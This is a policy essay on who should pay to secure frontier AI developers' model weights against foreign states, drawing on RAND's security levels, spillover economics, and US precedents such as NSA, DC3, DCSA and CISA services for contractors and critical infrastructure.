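# Who pays to protect private companies from foreign states: public cost-sharing precedents and frontier AI developers

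## Who pays when a company must defend itself against a foreign state

Companies normally pay for their own security, including guards, locks, passwords and fraud teams. A company that spends too little on these loses money to criminals until it spends more. But governments have often paid part of the bill for defense against foreign states and terrorists, or arranged for someone else to pay it. Cost-sharing means any arrangement in which someone other than the protected company (taxpayers, customers or a government buyer) bears part of its security cost. The United States has shared the cost of protecting weapons makers, power grids and airports, and Britain and other countries share such costs in different ways. The money goes to protective security, which means protecting people, buildings and computer systems against spying, sabotage and attack.

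Few companies can match the skills and patience of a foreign intelligence service. The service does not need to profit from any one operation, and the state that sends its officers will not prosecute them. Its attacks also cost less than outsiders tend to assume. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, points out that states reuse the tools and access they develop, so one more operation costs far less than the capability behind it. RAND could gauge the size of such programs only from scattered clues, including an FBI director's remark implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Even heavy spending on defense does not guarantee security. Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies have all suffered severe breaches.

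The question of who should pay now applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, because a spy could steal their main product by copying a file. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, says the leading American models are currently vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party. Protection is uneven, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have made no public security commitments.

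### Model weights and the five security levels

The file in question holds the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Whoever copies them has the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which such models read and write. A thief skips the first expense and pays only the second. (A developer that publishes its weights has nothing left to protect in this respect, so the question concerns companies that keep theirs closed.)

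RAND sorted attacks into five classes by the effort behind them and defined a security level for each. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) later extended the scale to the know-how behind the models.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Comparable effort | Budget of the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
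| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state services | 100 specialists, one year, with state resources | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

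Any large business expects to pay for its own defense against the attackers covered by the first three levels. The argument about sharing the cost begins at SL4. Attacks of that class are routine, since the top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred a year, while only a handful of operations belong to the highest class. RAND writes that a system at SL4 can "likely" stop most attacks of its class, but more cautiously that one could "plausibly" claim the same for SL5.

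### The spillover argument

A company deciding how much to spend on security weighs the losses it would suffer itself. Theft can also hurt people who had no part in the decision, a harm that economists call an externality, or spillover. The White House Council of Economic Advisers warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that spillovers may lead companies to rationally underinvest in cybersecurity. The spillovers from stolen model weights could be large. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that a rival state that steals the weights might wipe out years of national technological advantage. The state could also remove the model's safeguards against misuse and pass it on to others.

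A security measure can be worth buying for society but not for the developer that would pay for it. In a hypothetical case, a measure costs $600 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10 percent to 5 percent. A theft would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $50 billion. The measure would reduce the developer's own expected losses by $500 million a year (5 percent of $10 billion), which is $100 million less than its price, so the developer declines it. It would reduce total expected losses, including the developer's, by $3 billion a year (5 percent of $60 billion), or five times its price.

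The economist Peter Orszag made the same case about terrorism, arguing that a major attack on a private site damages the country's sovereignty and standing much as an invasion would, and that owners don't take that harm into account. He added that weak security at a chemical plant can let terrorists steal materials for an attack elsewhere. The theft of model weights resembles the second case more closely, because the worst harm may come later and to people with no connection to the developer.

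Competition widens the gap. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo proposes a government-led program that includes data centers costing tens of billions of dollars. He argues that a developer that invests heavily in security on its own falls behind rivals that do not. As an example of a spillover, he describes a foreign state planting a hidden flaw in an American model for use in wartime, which would not affect the company's profits in peacetime.

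Nobody has measured how large the gap is. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, objects that a market failure of this sort is something that does not happen, so analysts can at best infer it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, report a second objection, that developers already have commercial and reputational reasons to guard their property, and that many of them have the money and talent to do it. They reply that developers' published security policies are not binding, and that former employees have described a lax approach driven by the wish to move fast.

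The first objection is right that the $50 billion figure could be wrong by a wide margin, but the conclusion can hold despite a large error. In the invented example, the measure pays for itself once the harm to others exceeds $2 billion, since 5 percent of the combined $12 billion loss is $600 million. Even very large spillovers, however, do not justify unlimited budgets. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, extended a standard model of security spending and found that spillovers raise the socially best amount by at most 37 percent of the loss that outsiders can expect. In the example, that expected loss is $5 billion a year (10 percent of $50 billion), which would justify at most $1.85 billion of extra spending. The exact share depends on the model's assumptions about how quickly extra spending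 loses its effect.

### Requiring security and paying for it

Suppose a law required the developer to adopt the measure. The developer would lose $100 million a year, everyone else would gain $2.5 billion, and the treasury would spend nothing. Either of two subsidies would have the same effect on security. The figures below, in millions of dollars a year, compare each arrangement with doing nothing.

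| Arrangement | Developer | Taxpayers | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement, no public money | −100 | 0 | +2,500 | +2,400 |
| Grant of $150 million | +50 | −150 | +2,500 | +2,400 |
| Government pays the whole cost | +500 | −600 | +2,500 | +2,400 |

The total is the same in every row. The spillover argument proves that someone must act, and it leaves open who must pay.

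Writers who agree that private incentives to invest in security are too weak have drawn different conclusions about who should pay. A report that ASIS summarized in *Is the Free Market Best for Homeland Security* (2005) included among its strategies both making industry face the full cost of possible losses and having taxpayers finance the security. A finding quoted in *Cybersecurity Cost of Quality* (2017) supports "regulations and/or incentives" without choosing between them. In *Homeland Security* (2004), Orszag accepted that private incentives are too weak but rejected a tax subsidy as unsound policy. He treated why government should step in, how it should do so, and who should pay as separate questions. *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (2026) leans toward public funding because cybersecurity, like vaccination, protects people who did not contribute to its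 cost. Vaccination is an imperfect precedent for public funding, however, because authorities have both paid for it and required it.

Security regulation of private companies has a long history. Mitch and colleagues studied American security regimes in several industries and found that overseers created them because they thought market forces were too weak to produce enough security. Nuclear plant operators must adopt safeguards as a condition of their licenses. Chemical plants with dangerous materials had a similar duty until the law requiring it lapsed in 2023. Other regimes reward compliance, for example by making companies that comply eligible for government contracts.

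A government can also change who bears the loss. If the developer in the example had to compensate everyone harmed by a theft, it would face the full $60 billion loss and would buy the measure on its own. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, models companies whose clients cannot see how much they spend on security. In the model, the companies spend too little, and either a required minimum or a law that shifts losses from clients to companies raises spending to the best attainable level. Shifting losses works less well for stolen weights than for stolen client records, because the victims may be strangers in another country, a court would have to trace their injury to the theft, and the developer would have to be able to pay. A required minimum avoids these problems.

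The equal totals in the table rest on simplifying assumptions, including that the developer carries on as before no matter who pays. Much of the disagreement about payment concerns what happens when these assumptions fail. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could shut out smaller companies and slow even rich ones, which would benefit competitors in countries with looser rules. If the public pays, some of the money will go to security that companies would have bought anyway. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) distinguishes organizations by their ability to pay. It recommends letting consumers sue companies that neglect reasonable precautions, and subsidizing services for organizations that lack the funds and expertise.

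The table also assumes that the developer can obtain the measure, but some defenses against states are not for sale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft written with input from AI companies, leaves open whether private background checks can ever screen staff well enough, or whether developers will need access to government vetting. CSET makes a similar point about intelligence on foreign hackers, which agencies hold and companies lack. A law cannot compel a company to do what only a government can do, so the state may have to contribute something even where the owner pays for everything else. Whether the state should charge for that contribution is again a separate question.

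### Seven ways of paying

Economics does not settle who should pay, so the answer depends on views of fairness. One view is that the developer chose to build a dangerous asset and keeps the profits, so it should pay for guarding it as a cost of doing business. Another is that the developer is the victim of an attack on the nation, so the public should pay, just as it pays for the navy that protects coastal towns. Orszag and Litan (2002), in *A Complicated Intersection*, thought the federal government must be largely responsible for the national border, but found the question harder for office buildings, arenas and chemical plants.

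Governments have more tools than a simple choice between taxing and commanding. Kirschner, Levy and Cordes, in *Achieving Greater Homeland Security*, count both tools that draw on the federal budget and tools that do not. Seven ways of paying recur in the precedents, each with its own idea of who owes the money:

- Free services: an agency inspects, warns or advises companies without charge. The taxpayer should pay, because defense against foreign states is a public duty even when the target is private.
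- Grants: the government gives money toward security that the recipient buys for itself. The taxpayer should pay for the part of the benefit that reaches the public.
- Contract prices: a supplier includes its security costs in what it charges the government. The buyer should pay, since the buyer's secrets are at stake.
- Regulated rates: a utility collects the expense from its customers with a regulator's permission. The customer should pay, as someone who depends on the service.
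- User fees: everyone who uses a protected service pays a set charge, such as the security fee on an air ticket. Here too the customer should pay, in proportion to use.
- Federal operation: the government takes over the security work and does it with its own staff. The taxpayer should pay, because the task belongs to the state.
- Cover for losses: the government promises to bear part of any loss too large for private insurers, an arrangement known as a backstop. The owner should pay for protection and for ordinary losses, and the taxpayer only for a catastrophe.

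A single program can combine several of these arrangements. For instance, air travelers pay a fee toward screening that federal employees carry out at most American airports.

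## The case for free services, as given to defense contractors

The US government offers its defense contractors free help against foreign hackers. The officials who run the programs give two reasons. First, an intelligence agency can watch foreign hacking groups attack many targets, while a company sees only the attacks it notices on its own network. Second, much of the information spies look for on a contractor's network, such as the drawings for a weapon part, belongs to the military, so a theft harms the government as well as the company.

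William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, made the argument from knowledge in a 2011 speech reported by Infosecurity Magazine. He said the government held a "special sauce" of malicious code signatures from its intelligence work. The argument from ownership applies most strongly to small suppliers. Small businesses make up 70 percent of the supply chain in the defense industrial base, the contractors and subcontractors that supply the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War). Bailey Bickley, who leads work with these companies at the National Security Agency (NSA), said in an NSA article (2024), "We don't expect small businesses to defend against nation-state threats alone." She added that helping them served the interests of both NSA and the Defense Department.

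On this view, a fee makes little sense because it would deter the suppliers that most need help, and the government would share the loss when a spy stole what they held. The help is in-kind service, which means work, tools or intelligence instead of money.

### The 2011 pilot

The Defense Department began its cybersecurity program for contractors in 2008, according to *War Department's DIB Cybersecurity Program Seeking New Industry Partners* (Collins, 2026). Participating companies exchanged reports of attacks with the government. In May 2011 the department started a more ambitious pilot with about 20 contractors, including some of the biggest weapons makers. The NSA gave the commercial internet providers that served these companies classified signatures, which are patterns that identify known malicious code. The providers used the signatures to filter the contractors' incoming email.

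*Sharing Intelligence Helps Contractors Strengthen Cyber Defenses* (2011) reports that, halfway through the 90-day trial, Lynn told an industry audience it had already stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions. Carnegie Mellon University then evaluated the pilot for the Pentagon. The Pentagon did not release the study, but Nextgov's *DHS takes key role in DOD cybersecurity program* (2012) relays a press account of it. According to that account, the pilot detected 52 incidents of malicious activity, only two of them through NSA's data. The study did find that internet providers could handle classified intelligence and that companies and agencies could share information in this way.

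Two incidents in 52 is less than 4 percent. Lynn may have been counting blocked messages and the evaluators something larger, so both figures could be right, but outsiders cannot check without the study. Eric Rosenbach, the Pentagon's cyber policy official, defended the pilot as largely successful in Reuters' *Decision on expanding cyber defense program due in March* (2012). But he claimed only "some additional measure of protection" for it, and conceded that most public-private partnerships had added little to cybersecurity. Signatures can catch only attacks that somebody has already seen, and James Langevin, a congressman who specialized in cybersecurity, said that they would never be enough alone.

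The Department of Homeland Security took over relations with the internet providers in January 2012, but the Defense Department kept its own information-sharing program. At first it admitted only cleared defense contractors (companies that the US government has approved to hold classified information) that could store such material, about 2,650 companies in 2012. It admitted all cleared contractors in 2015 and opened the program to uncleared ones in 2024.

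### What NSA provides

The NSA set up its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in 2020, in a business park outside the agency's perimeter. The center now offers four services to defense contractors, and the Defense Department pays for them.

Protective DNS blocks connections to dangerous websites and servers. Computers find a server's numerical address by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. This happens when an employee clicks a link in a forged invoice, or when malicious software already on a machine contacts its operator for instructions. An enrolled company sends its lookups through a filter that checks each name against commercial lists of dangerous domains and a list from NSA. If the name is on a list, the filter withholds the address, so the page doesn't load or the malicious software can't reach its operator.

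The filter blocks only domain names that someone has identified as dangerous. It does not stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password or connects directly to an IP address.

For attack surface management, NSA inventories the company's internet-facing equipment, scans it for weaknesses, and ranks those weaknesses partly by whether hackers are currently exploiting them. Automated penetration testing uses software to imitate an attacker who is already inside the network. The software reports the weaknesses it could use and can run again to confirm that repairs worked. Threat intelligence collaboration gives companies non-public warnings specific to the defense industry and lets them ask NSA's analysts questions.

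NSA has to remove secret details from such warnings before sending them. Morgan Adamski, who directed the center at the time, said in SIGNAL Media's *NSA Collaboration Center Cuts Cybersecurity Chaos* that this now took minutes or hours, down from weeks or months.

The company must still fix the problems that the scans and tests find. The service sheet, NSA's *Cybersecurity Services*, matches the four services to four requirements in the federal security standard for contractors. The company is responsible for meeting the other requirements and for proving it under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC).

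In return, NSA gets data on the companies' lookups, about 70 million a day in 2024, which it analyzes for signs of how foreign states are targeting contractors. Kristina Walter, a later chief of the center, said on the center's web page that industry had proved as important as other government agencies to NSA's understanding of threats.

### What the Cyber Crime Center provides

The Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3) began in 1998 and examines digital evidence for investigators. It also runs the 2008 information-sharing program through a unit called the DoD-DIB Collaborative Information Sharing Environment (DCISE). A member company can report suspicious activity to DCISE, whose analysts study it and warn other members without naming the company that reported it. Members also get malware analysis and meetings with government analysts. Those with the right clearances and equipment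 can receive classified threat information.

In *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program* (Host, 2026), DCISE director Terry Kalka explained the department's interest. Commanders need to know what a thief has taken, so that they can change a weapons purchase or a mission, and whether ransomware has stopped a munitions supplier from delivering. This information benefits the government directly, whatever the company gains.

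DC3's *DoD Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Services* lists further services, including simulated attacks on a company's systems, structured reviews of its security, and live monitoring of its network traffic with optional blocking of malicious connections. Under a separate program begun in 2024, outside researchers look for flaws in a company's public-facing systems and report them privately. Companies can use this program without joining DCISE.

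### What cleared companies receive

Cleared contractors deal with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the federal government's classified contracts. DCSA decides whether a company may hold classified information, inspects its security, approves the computer systems it uses to process that information, and trains its security officers. The government pays for the background investigations of staff who need clearances.

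*Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports DCSA's spending. DCSA spent $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year between 2019 and 2023 on vetting people, including government employees as well as contractors' staff. In fiscal year 2025 it spent $163.2 million on overseeing cleared companies, or about $13,000 for each of the 12,500 facilities in the program, although that total includes early work on a new database.

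The terms differ from one agency to another:

| | NSA center | DCISE | DCSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Any company with a defense contract or subcontract, or with access to non-public Defense Department information | Contractors whose unclassified systems hold or transmit protected defense information | Companies that need classified information for government work and pass DCSA's checks |
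| What the company agrees to | A framework agreement with the department; non-disclosure agreements cover the partnership | A framework agreement; members use the threat data only for defense and keep it inside the program | The federal manual on industrial security, which binds every cleared company |
| What it receives | DNS filtering, scans, penetration tests, threat intelligence | Threat reports, malware analysis, monitoring, help after incidents | Background investigations, inspections, advice, training |
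| What it must still provide | Repairs, security staff and every other safeguard | A digital certificate costing a few hundred dollars, and people who can act on the reports | A security program, a program against insider threats, and corrections after inspections |

NSA's eligibility test is the easiest to pass, and a frontier AI developer with a defense contract would seem to meet it. DCSA's arrangement is the least like a gift, because a cleared company gets free investigations and inspections but loses access to classified work if it fails to protect the secrets.

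### How many companies take part

Enrollment at NSA has grown quickly. In 2021 the center provided its DNS filter to NSA's first 40 contractors, and SecurityWeek later reported that more than 600 organizations were using the center's free services. NSA (2024) reported in its annual cybersecurity review that 1,000 companies had enrolled by the end of fiscal year 2024. Adamski said more than 90 percent of participants were small and medium-sized businesses.

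| Program | Companies or sites reached | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA services (2024) | 1,000 companies | More than 100,000 in the defense industrial base | Under 1% |
| DCISE (May 2026) | 1,300 companies | Up to 80,000 eligible | About 1.6% |
| DCSA security reviews (fiscal year 2025) | 4,634 reviews | 12,500 cleared facilities | About 37% |

When the Defense Department opened DCISE to uncleared companies, in the Federal Register's *Department of Defense (DoD)’s Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities* (2024), it estimated that about 8,000 would apply. Membership was near 1,000 at the time and had risen by only about 300 two years later. The true share of companies enrolled is somewhat higher than the table suggests, because 80,000 is the largest number that might hold protected information, and some of those companies have the relevant clause in their contracts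 but never receive any.

Price can hardly explain the low numbers. The old eligibility rules explain part of them, since 45 percent of the companies that applied in 2022 did not qualify. DCISE also stopped admitting members until it reopened in 2026. Another reason may be that threat reports help only companies with someone who can use them. DCISE issued 170,503 technical indicators of malicious activity in 2025, according to DC3's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). A machine shop without a security specialist would have little use for such a list, but it could switch on a DNS filter and leave it running.

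DCISE offers less individual attention. In 2025 it held 26 analyst meetings and outreach sessions with individual companies, or one for every 50 members. The budget for such work is hard to establish because the main support contract for most of DC3, which was worth up to $563 million over five years, also pays for forensics and other work unrelated to contractors. NSA does not appear to publish what its services cost.

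### Agency claims and independent evidence

Most of the favorable evidence comes from the agencies. The owner of one small manufacturer, whom NSA identified only as Mike T., said connecting to the DNS filter took 15 minutes. He called it "one less expense", which suggests he might otherwise have paid for something similar. If so, the free service only replaced private spending.

NSA's service sheet reports four billion blocked instances of malicious or suspicious activity. Indicators that NSA supplied accounted for just over 140 million of these, or 3.5 percent, which is close to the share in the 2011 evaluation. The rest presumably came from the commercial lists, which a company could buy for itself. Among some 20 suppliers to the US military command in Europe, however, NSA's indicators accounted for 3.2 million of 3.4 million blocked threats, or 94 percent. NSA does not explain the difference.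 It may reflect a campaign against those particular suppliers, or a few infected machines that kept trying to reach the same address.

These counts cannot show how many breaches the filter prevented. A better test would compare break-ins at enrolled companies with break-ins at similar companies outside the program, but neither NSA nor anyone else seems to have published such a comparison. The penetration tests come closer to measuring a result. In a small pilot, companies found more than 25,000 weaknesses inside their networks and quickly repaired thousands of the most serious, though they might have found some of these without the tests.

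Outsiders have also not tested Kalka's claim that 95 percent of DCISE's threat data is unavailable from commercial sources. Even if the claim is accurate, the data helps only if members receive it in time and act on it, and the program depends on members to report what they see. In the SolarWinds attack, hackers spread malicious code through a software maker's updates. According to HSToday, DC3 officials told GAO that several contractors had noticed the code but did not report it because they had not seen it run or take any data. In the same audit, published in 2022, GAO found that the Defense Department had not fully implemented its own processes for managing cyber incidents.

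GAO's 2026 audit of DCSA provides the best independent evidence on any of the three agencies, and it describes a service that works but lacks staff. Inspectors found real weaknesses, 1,032 of which were still open in September 2025. The agency also recorded 815 security violations during the fiscal year, mostly from companies' own reports that classified information had reached an unclassified system. DCSA officials said that each year a review was delayed multiplied the number of weaknesses they found by 1.5 to 2.5. Yet the agency completed only about a third of the reviews required in fiscal year 2023.

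DCSA has struggled to make do with limited staff. A center with 58 workers, most of them on contract, oversees about 5,000 lower-risk facilities that keep no classified material on site. All 12 groups of regional staff that GAO interviewed criticized the center. Regional staff have an interest in asking for more colleagues, but the center's managers agreed that it was short of people. In 2023, DCSA proposed several ways to expand, the largest of which would have added 436 field posts. By September 2025, the Pentagon office that oversees DCSA had adopted none of them, and officials there said the proposals lacked supporting data.

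### Few companies and only the basics

Critics of free services can point out that the program has enrolled about one company in a hundred, which leaves most of the supply chain as it was, and that a DNS filter will not stop a determined intelligence service.

Supporters can reasonably reply that NSA's help reaches beyond the companies it enrolls. NSA also passes intelligence to roughly 100 large businesses, including internet and cloud providers, which can use it to protect all their customers. This approach repeats the design of the 2011 pilot on a larger scale, and it could protect contractors that have never heard of the center. NSA says that such partnerships extend to billions of devices, though that figure doesn't measure how much protection they add.

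NSA also chooses some companies by their importance to the military. It helped more than 50 carriers that move cargo and troops for the armed forces, and found known software flaws at several of them. Those carriers patched the flaws within hours and confirmed that no one had broken in. One such intervention may matter more than a hundred routine enrollments. The argument applies best to DNS filtering and scanning, because adding a company costs little and the government could raise enrollment by advertising the services or writing them into contracts. It applies poorly to inspection, because DCSA has already enrolled every cleared facility and struggles to find enough inspectors to visit them.

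The complaint about basics is harder to dismiss. Adamski said the services focus on "the most common attack vectors", but NSA points out that states as well as criminals often enter through publicly known flaws. Closing those flaws forces a foreign state to work harder or to use a secret method it might prefer to save. That may be enough to protect a small supplier, since the state can turn to an easier target.

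Free services are not enough to protect a company that a leading state has made a priority target. NSA's own review describes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that entered American infrastructure networks and used the tools already there to blend in with normal activity. Blocking a list of malicious domains offers little protection against such an intruder. On RAND's scale, filtering and routine scanning help mainly against attacks below the SL4 class.

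The case for free provision is therefore strongest for staff vetting and intelligence about foreign operations, which even a rich company cannot buy. The case for free filters and scans depends on the supplier being too small or too unskilled to arrange its own. This is true of Mike T., with a workforce of 8 to 32 people, but much less true of a company that can pay for a security department.

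## The case for public help to critical infrastructure, in kind and in cash

Supporters of public help argue that when many people depend on a privately owned service, help should not require a government contract. A small water company that has never worked for the Pentagon cannot enroll in NSA's services for defense contractors, but everyone in town loses water if hackers stop its pumps. The United States applies this reasoning to critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water and communications whose failure would seriously harm the country. Federal policy sorts these systems into 16 sectors, and frontier AI developers have no sector of their own. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that Congress established in 2018, works with all 16 sectors and gives owners free services.

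Part of the case for public help is that small operators need it. In Axios' *Top U.S. cyber agency keeps shrinking under Trump 2.0* (2025), a cybersecurity expert named Grotto called it "a fool's errand" to expect a rural water utility to take on China's Ministry of State Security. Small operators also have few customers to share the cost. If a security specialist costs $150,000 a year, a company with 1,000 customers would have to collect $150 from each, while a company with a million customers would need 15 cents from each. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reports that free help has been transformational for small water utilities and rural hospitals.

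The other part of the case is about consequences, because an attack on a large power company or telephone network can harm millions of people beyond the company itself. The operators whose failure would do the most damage are often rich enough to buy their own security, so aid based on consequences would go to different recipients than aid based on need. CISA tries to serve both groups by offering basic scanning to any infrastructure organization that asks and reserving its closest monitoring for a few whose failure would matter most.

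### What CISA offers

| Service | Who can get it | Timing | What the organization must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanning | Any US infrastructure organization or government body | Starts within about three business days, then runs continuously | Nothing compulsory |
| Risk and vulnerability assessment | The same organizations, on request | About two weeks of testing | Cooperate with the testers; repairs are voluntary |
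| Visit by a protective security advisor | Infrastructure owners and operators | By appointment | Nothing compulsory |
| CyberSentry monitoring | A limited set of highly targeted operators | Continuous | Sign an agreement and give CISA access to detailed network traffic |

Scanning is the easiest help to obtain. An organization signs up by email, and CISA then checks its internet-facing equipment for known weaknesses. According to CISA's *Cyber Hygiene Services*, the first report arrives within two weeks after scanning starts. Later reports come weekly, with separate alerts for urgent problems. The reports recommend fixes and compare each week with the one before. A companion service examines websites in more depth and reports monthly.

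The scanner works only from outside a utility's network. Industrial Cyber's *CISA and partners publish a fact sheet on free cyber vulnerability scanning* quotes CISA's assurance to water utilities that its scanning cannot reach their private networks or change anything. CISA also promises to get an organization's written consent before sharing findings that identify it. These limits make the service easy to accept, but scanning from outside cannot find an intruder already in the network.

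Some alerts draw on CISA's catalog of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, a list of software flaws that attackers are actually using. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that the catalog becomes more valuable as AI uncovers more flaws (FDD, 2026). Organizations cannot fix every flaw at once, so they need to know which to fix first.

In a risk and vulnerability assessment, CISA's staff go further and try to break in. They usually spend a week attacking from outside and a week testing the internal network, then recommend repairs. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agency's 2027 budget request would cut $19.3 million and perhaps 240 penetration tests, a reduction of about 60 percent. That implies roughly 400 tests a year at about $80,000 each, if the money pays for little else.

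CISA also runs red-team exercises, in which its staff imitate a real attacker to test whether defenders notice. Bennet (2026), in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*, describes two that infrastructure organizations had requested. In one, the team broke into several workstations, gained wider network privileges and moved on to other systems, and the organization's security center never raised an alarm. In the other, defenders caught the first intrusion. The team then continued as if it had already got in, and the defenders stopped some of that activity too. CISA published the lessons so that organizations it had not tested could use them.

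Protective security advisors are field staff who deal mainly with physical threats. They visit sites, discuss weak points with the owners and suggest improvements, such as better control over who can enter. CISA's regional cybersecurity advisors do similar work for computer systems. CISA describes them as a gateway to its other services, which is useful to a small operator that may not know what to ask for.

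CyberSentry comes closest to the protection a company would want against a foreign state. CISA places sensors inside a partner's network to monitor both office computers and operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. Analysts compare the traffic with sensitive government intelligence. If they find something suspicious, they notify the partner, help it respond and can send more people on request. Partners pay no fees or equipment costs, according to CISA's *CyberSentry Program*.

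According to CISA's (2023) fact sheet on the program, analysts searched the data from all partners after the SolarWinds attack and identified the partners at risk within a few hours. In another case from the fact sheet, the sensors detected an attacker copying data out of a network. The partner had a report on the stolen data within hours of the break-in and isolated the infected systems soon afterwards. Because the analysts see the traffic themselves, they depend less on companies' reports than DCISE does.

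CISA chose these examples, so they show what the program can do when it works well. The fact sheet does not give the number of partners or the number of intrusions the sensors missed.

### Uptake and results

CISA says that organizations using its scans typically reduce their risk and exposure by 40 percent within 12 months. Like NSA's counts, this figure comes without a comparison to non-users. If exposure also fell by 30 percent among similar non-users, for example because software makers had started installing fixes automatically, the scans would account for only 10 of the 40 percentage points.

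An earlier analysis has the same weakness. CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals* reported progress on two basic security goals across nearly 3,500 organizations that had enrolled in scanning before April 2022. Following a fixed group keeps newcomers from distorting the trend, but every organization in the group used the scanning, so there were no non-users for comparison. Organizations that volunteer for scans may also care more about security than those that don't.

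There is less evidence on the in-person services. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* says observers have given mixed assessments of the government's infrastructure partnerships, some of which attracted little interest. In 2024, GAO reviewed CISA's help with operational technology. Most of the 13 outside organizations it consulted reported good experiences, but CISA had only four employees and five contractors to hunt for intruders in such systems and respond to attacks. CISA officials told GAO that this was too few people to handle major attacks in several places at once.

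Industry executives disagree about how much the in-person reviews mattered (Alger, 2026, *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*). Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs pointed out that the country has 50,000 small water utilities alone and that CISA's regional staff were never going to reach them all. He added that no public data showed how many operators had used the reviews or what difference they made. John Strand, who owns another security company, said that many users had neither the money nor the staff to replace the reviews. His company could gain customers when free help disappears, so self-interest does not explain his complaint.

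### Staff losses and budget cuts

CISA had limited capacity even before it began to shrink. Calderone estimated in September 2026 that it had lost about a third of its workforce over the previous 18 months. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, had announced plans to hire 600 people, but he could not tell how many had arrived.

In February 2026, CISA's acting director told Congress that if the department's funding lapsed, he planned to keep 888 of the agency's 2,341 employees (38 percent) at work, temporarily without pay (Gottumukkala, *Oversight Hearing*, 2026). They would run the operations center, respond to imminent threats and maintain shared services, but security assessments, training and exercises would face delays. The funding did lapse and had not been restored by April, according to Nextgov's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program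 in FY27 budget* (2026).

Geller (2026) reported on September 1, in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*, that CISA's regional staff would stop offering six kinds of review. These covered topics such as ransomware readiness, dependence on outside suppliers and incident handling. The best known, the Cyber Resilience Review, was an interview about how an organization manages cyber risk in normal times and in a crisis. CISA said it was removing redundancy and would direct organizations to its published performance goals instead, while Geller attributed the decision to workload concerns.

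The goals list the protections an organization should adopt first, but they do not provide an adviser to interpret its answers. Operators can still find the old questionnaires in earlier versions of CISA's free evaluation software, as Calderone noted, but they must complete them alone. Less than a year before the change, CISA (2025) had advertised hands-on help for state and local governments from regional advisers.

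The White House's proposal for fiscal year 2027 would cut CISA's budget further, to $2.49 billion, a net reduction of more than $385 million according to AFCEA, a professional association. Congress has not adopted the proposal. The table separates what has happened from what is only proposed.

| Service or resource | Change | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Six reviews by regional staff | Ended | In effect |
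| CISA's workforce | Down by about a third in 18 months | In effect, with some rehiring |
| Penetration tests | 240 fewer, about 60 percent | Proposed |
| CyberSentry | 75 percent less money | Proposed |
| Field advisers | 71 fewer | Proposed |

CISA says better technology would let it spend less on CyberSentry, which it still calls "a key capability". It may be able to spend less on the sensors, but partners also depend on analysts to interpret the alerts and help with the response.

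Congress has resisted some of the cuts to CISA. A funding package drafted in January 2026 set the agency's budget at $2.6 billion, about $300 million below its level at the time, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). But Nextgov's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026) reported that the package also required CISA to keep enough staff for its legal duties. Congress extended 2026 funding levels in September through December 11, according to the law firm Steptoe's newsletter *The Topline* (2026), but CISA had already dropped the six reviews by then.

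### The information-sharing law

Government warnings depend partly on what companies report. A company that reports an attack may worry that customers will sue it for disclosing their data. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces that fear by giving privacy and liability protections to companies that share information about threats with the government and each other. Congress wrote the act to last ten years.

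The law lapsed during the government shutdown in fall 2025 and again in early 2026. The September funding measure extended it until December 11. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) explains that most lawmakers in both parties support a long renewal, but Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, wants to settle concerns about free speech first. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has voted to extend the law through 2035 as part of the annual defense bill, which has stalled in the Senate.

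A lapse leaves CISA's scanners and sensors running but makes sharing information legally riskier. Company lawyers may therefore advise waiting, and the government may learn of a campaign too late to warn other targets. Industry groups told House leaders that a lapse would also endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and repair software flaws quickly.

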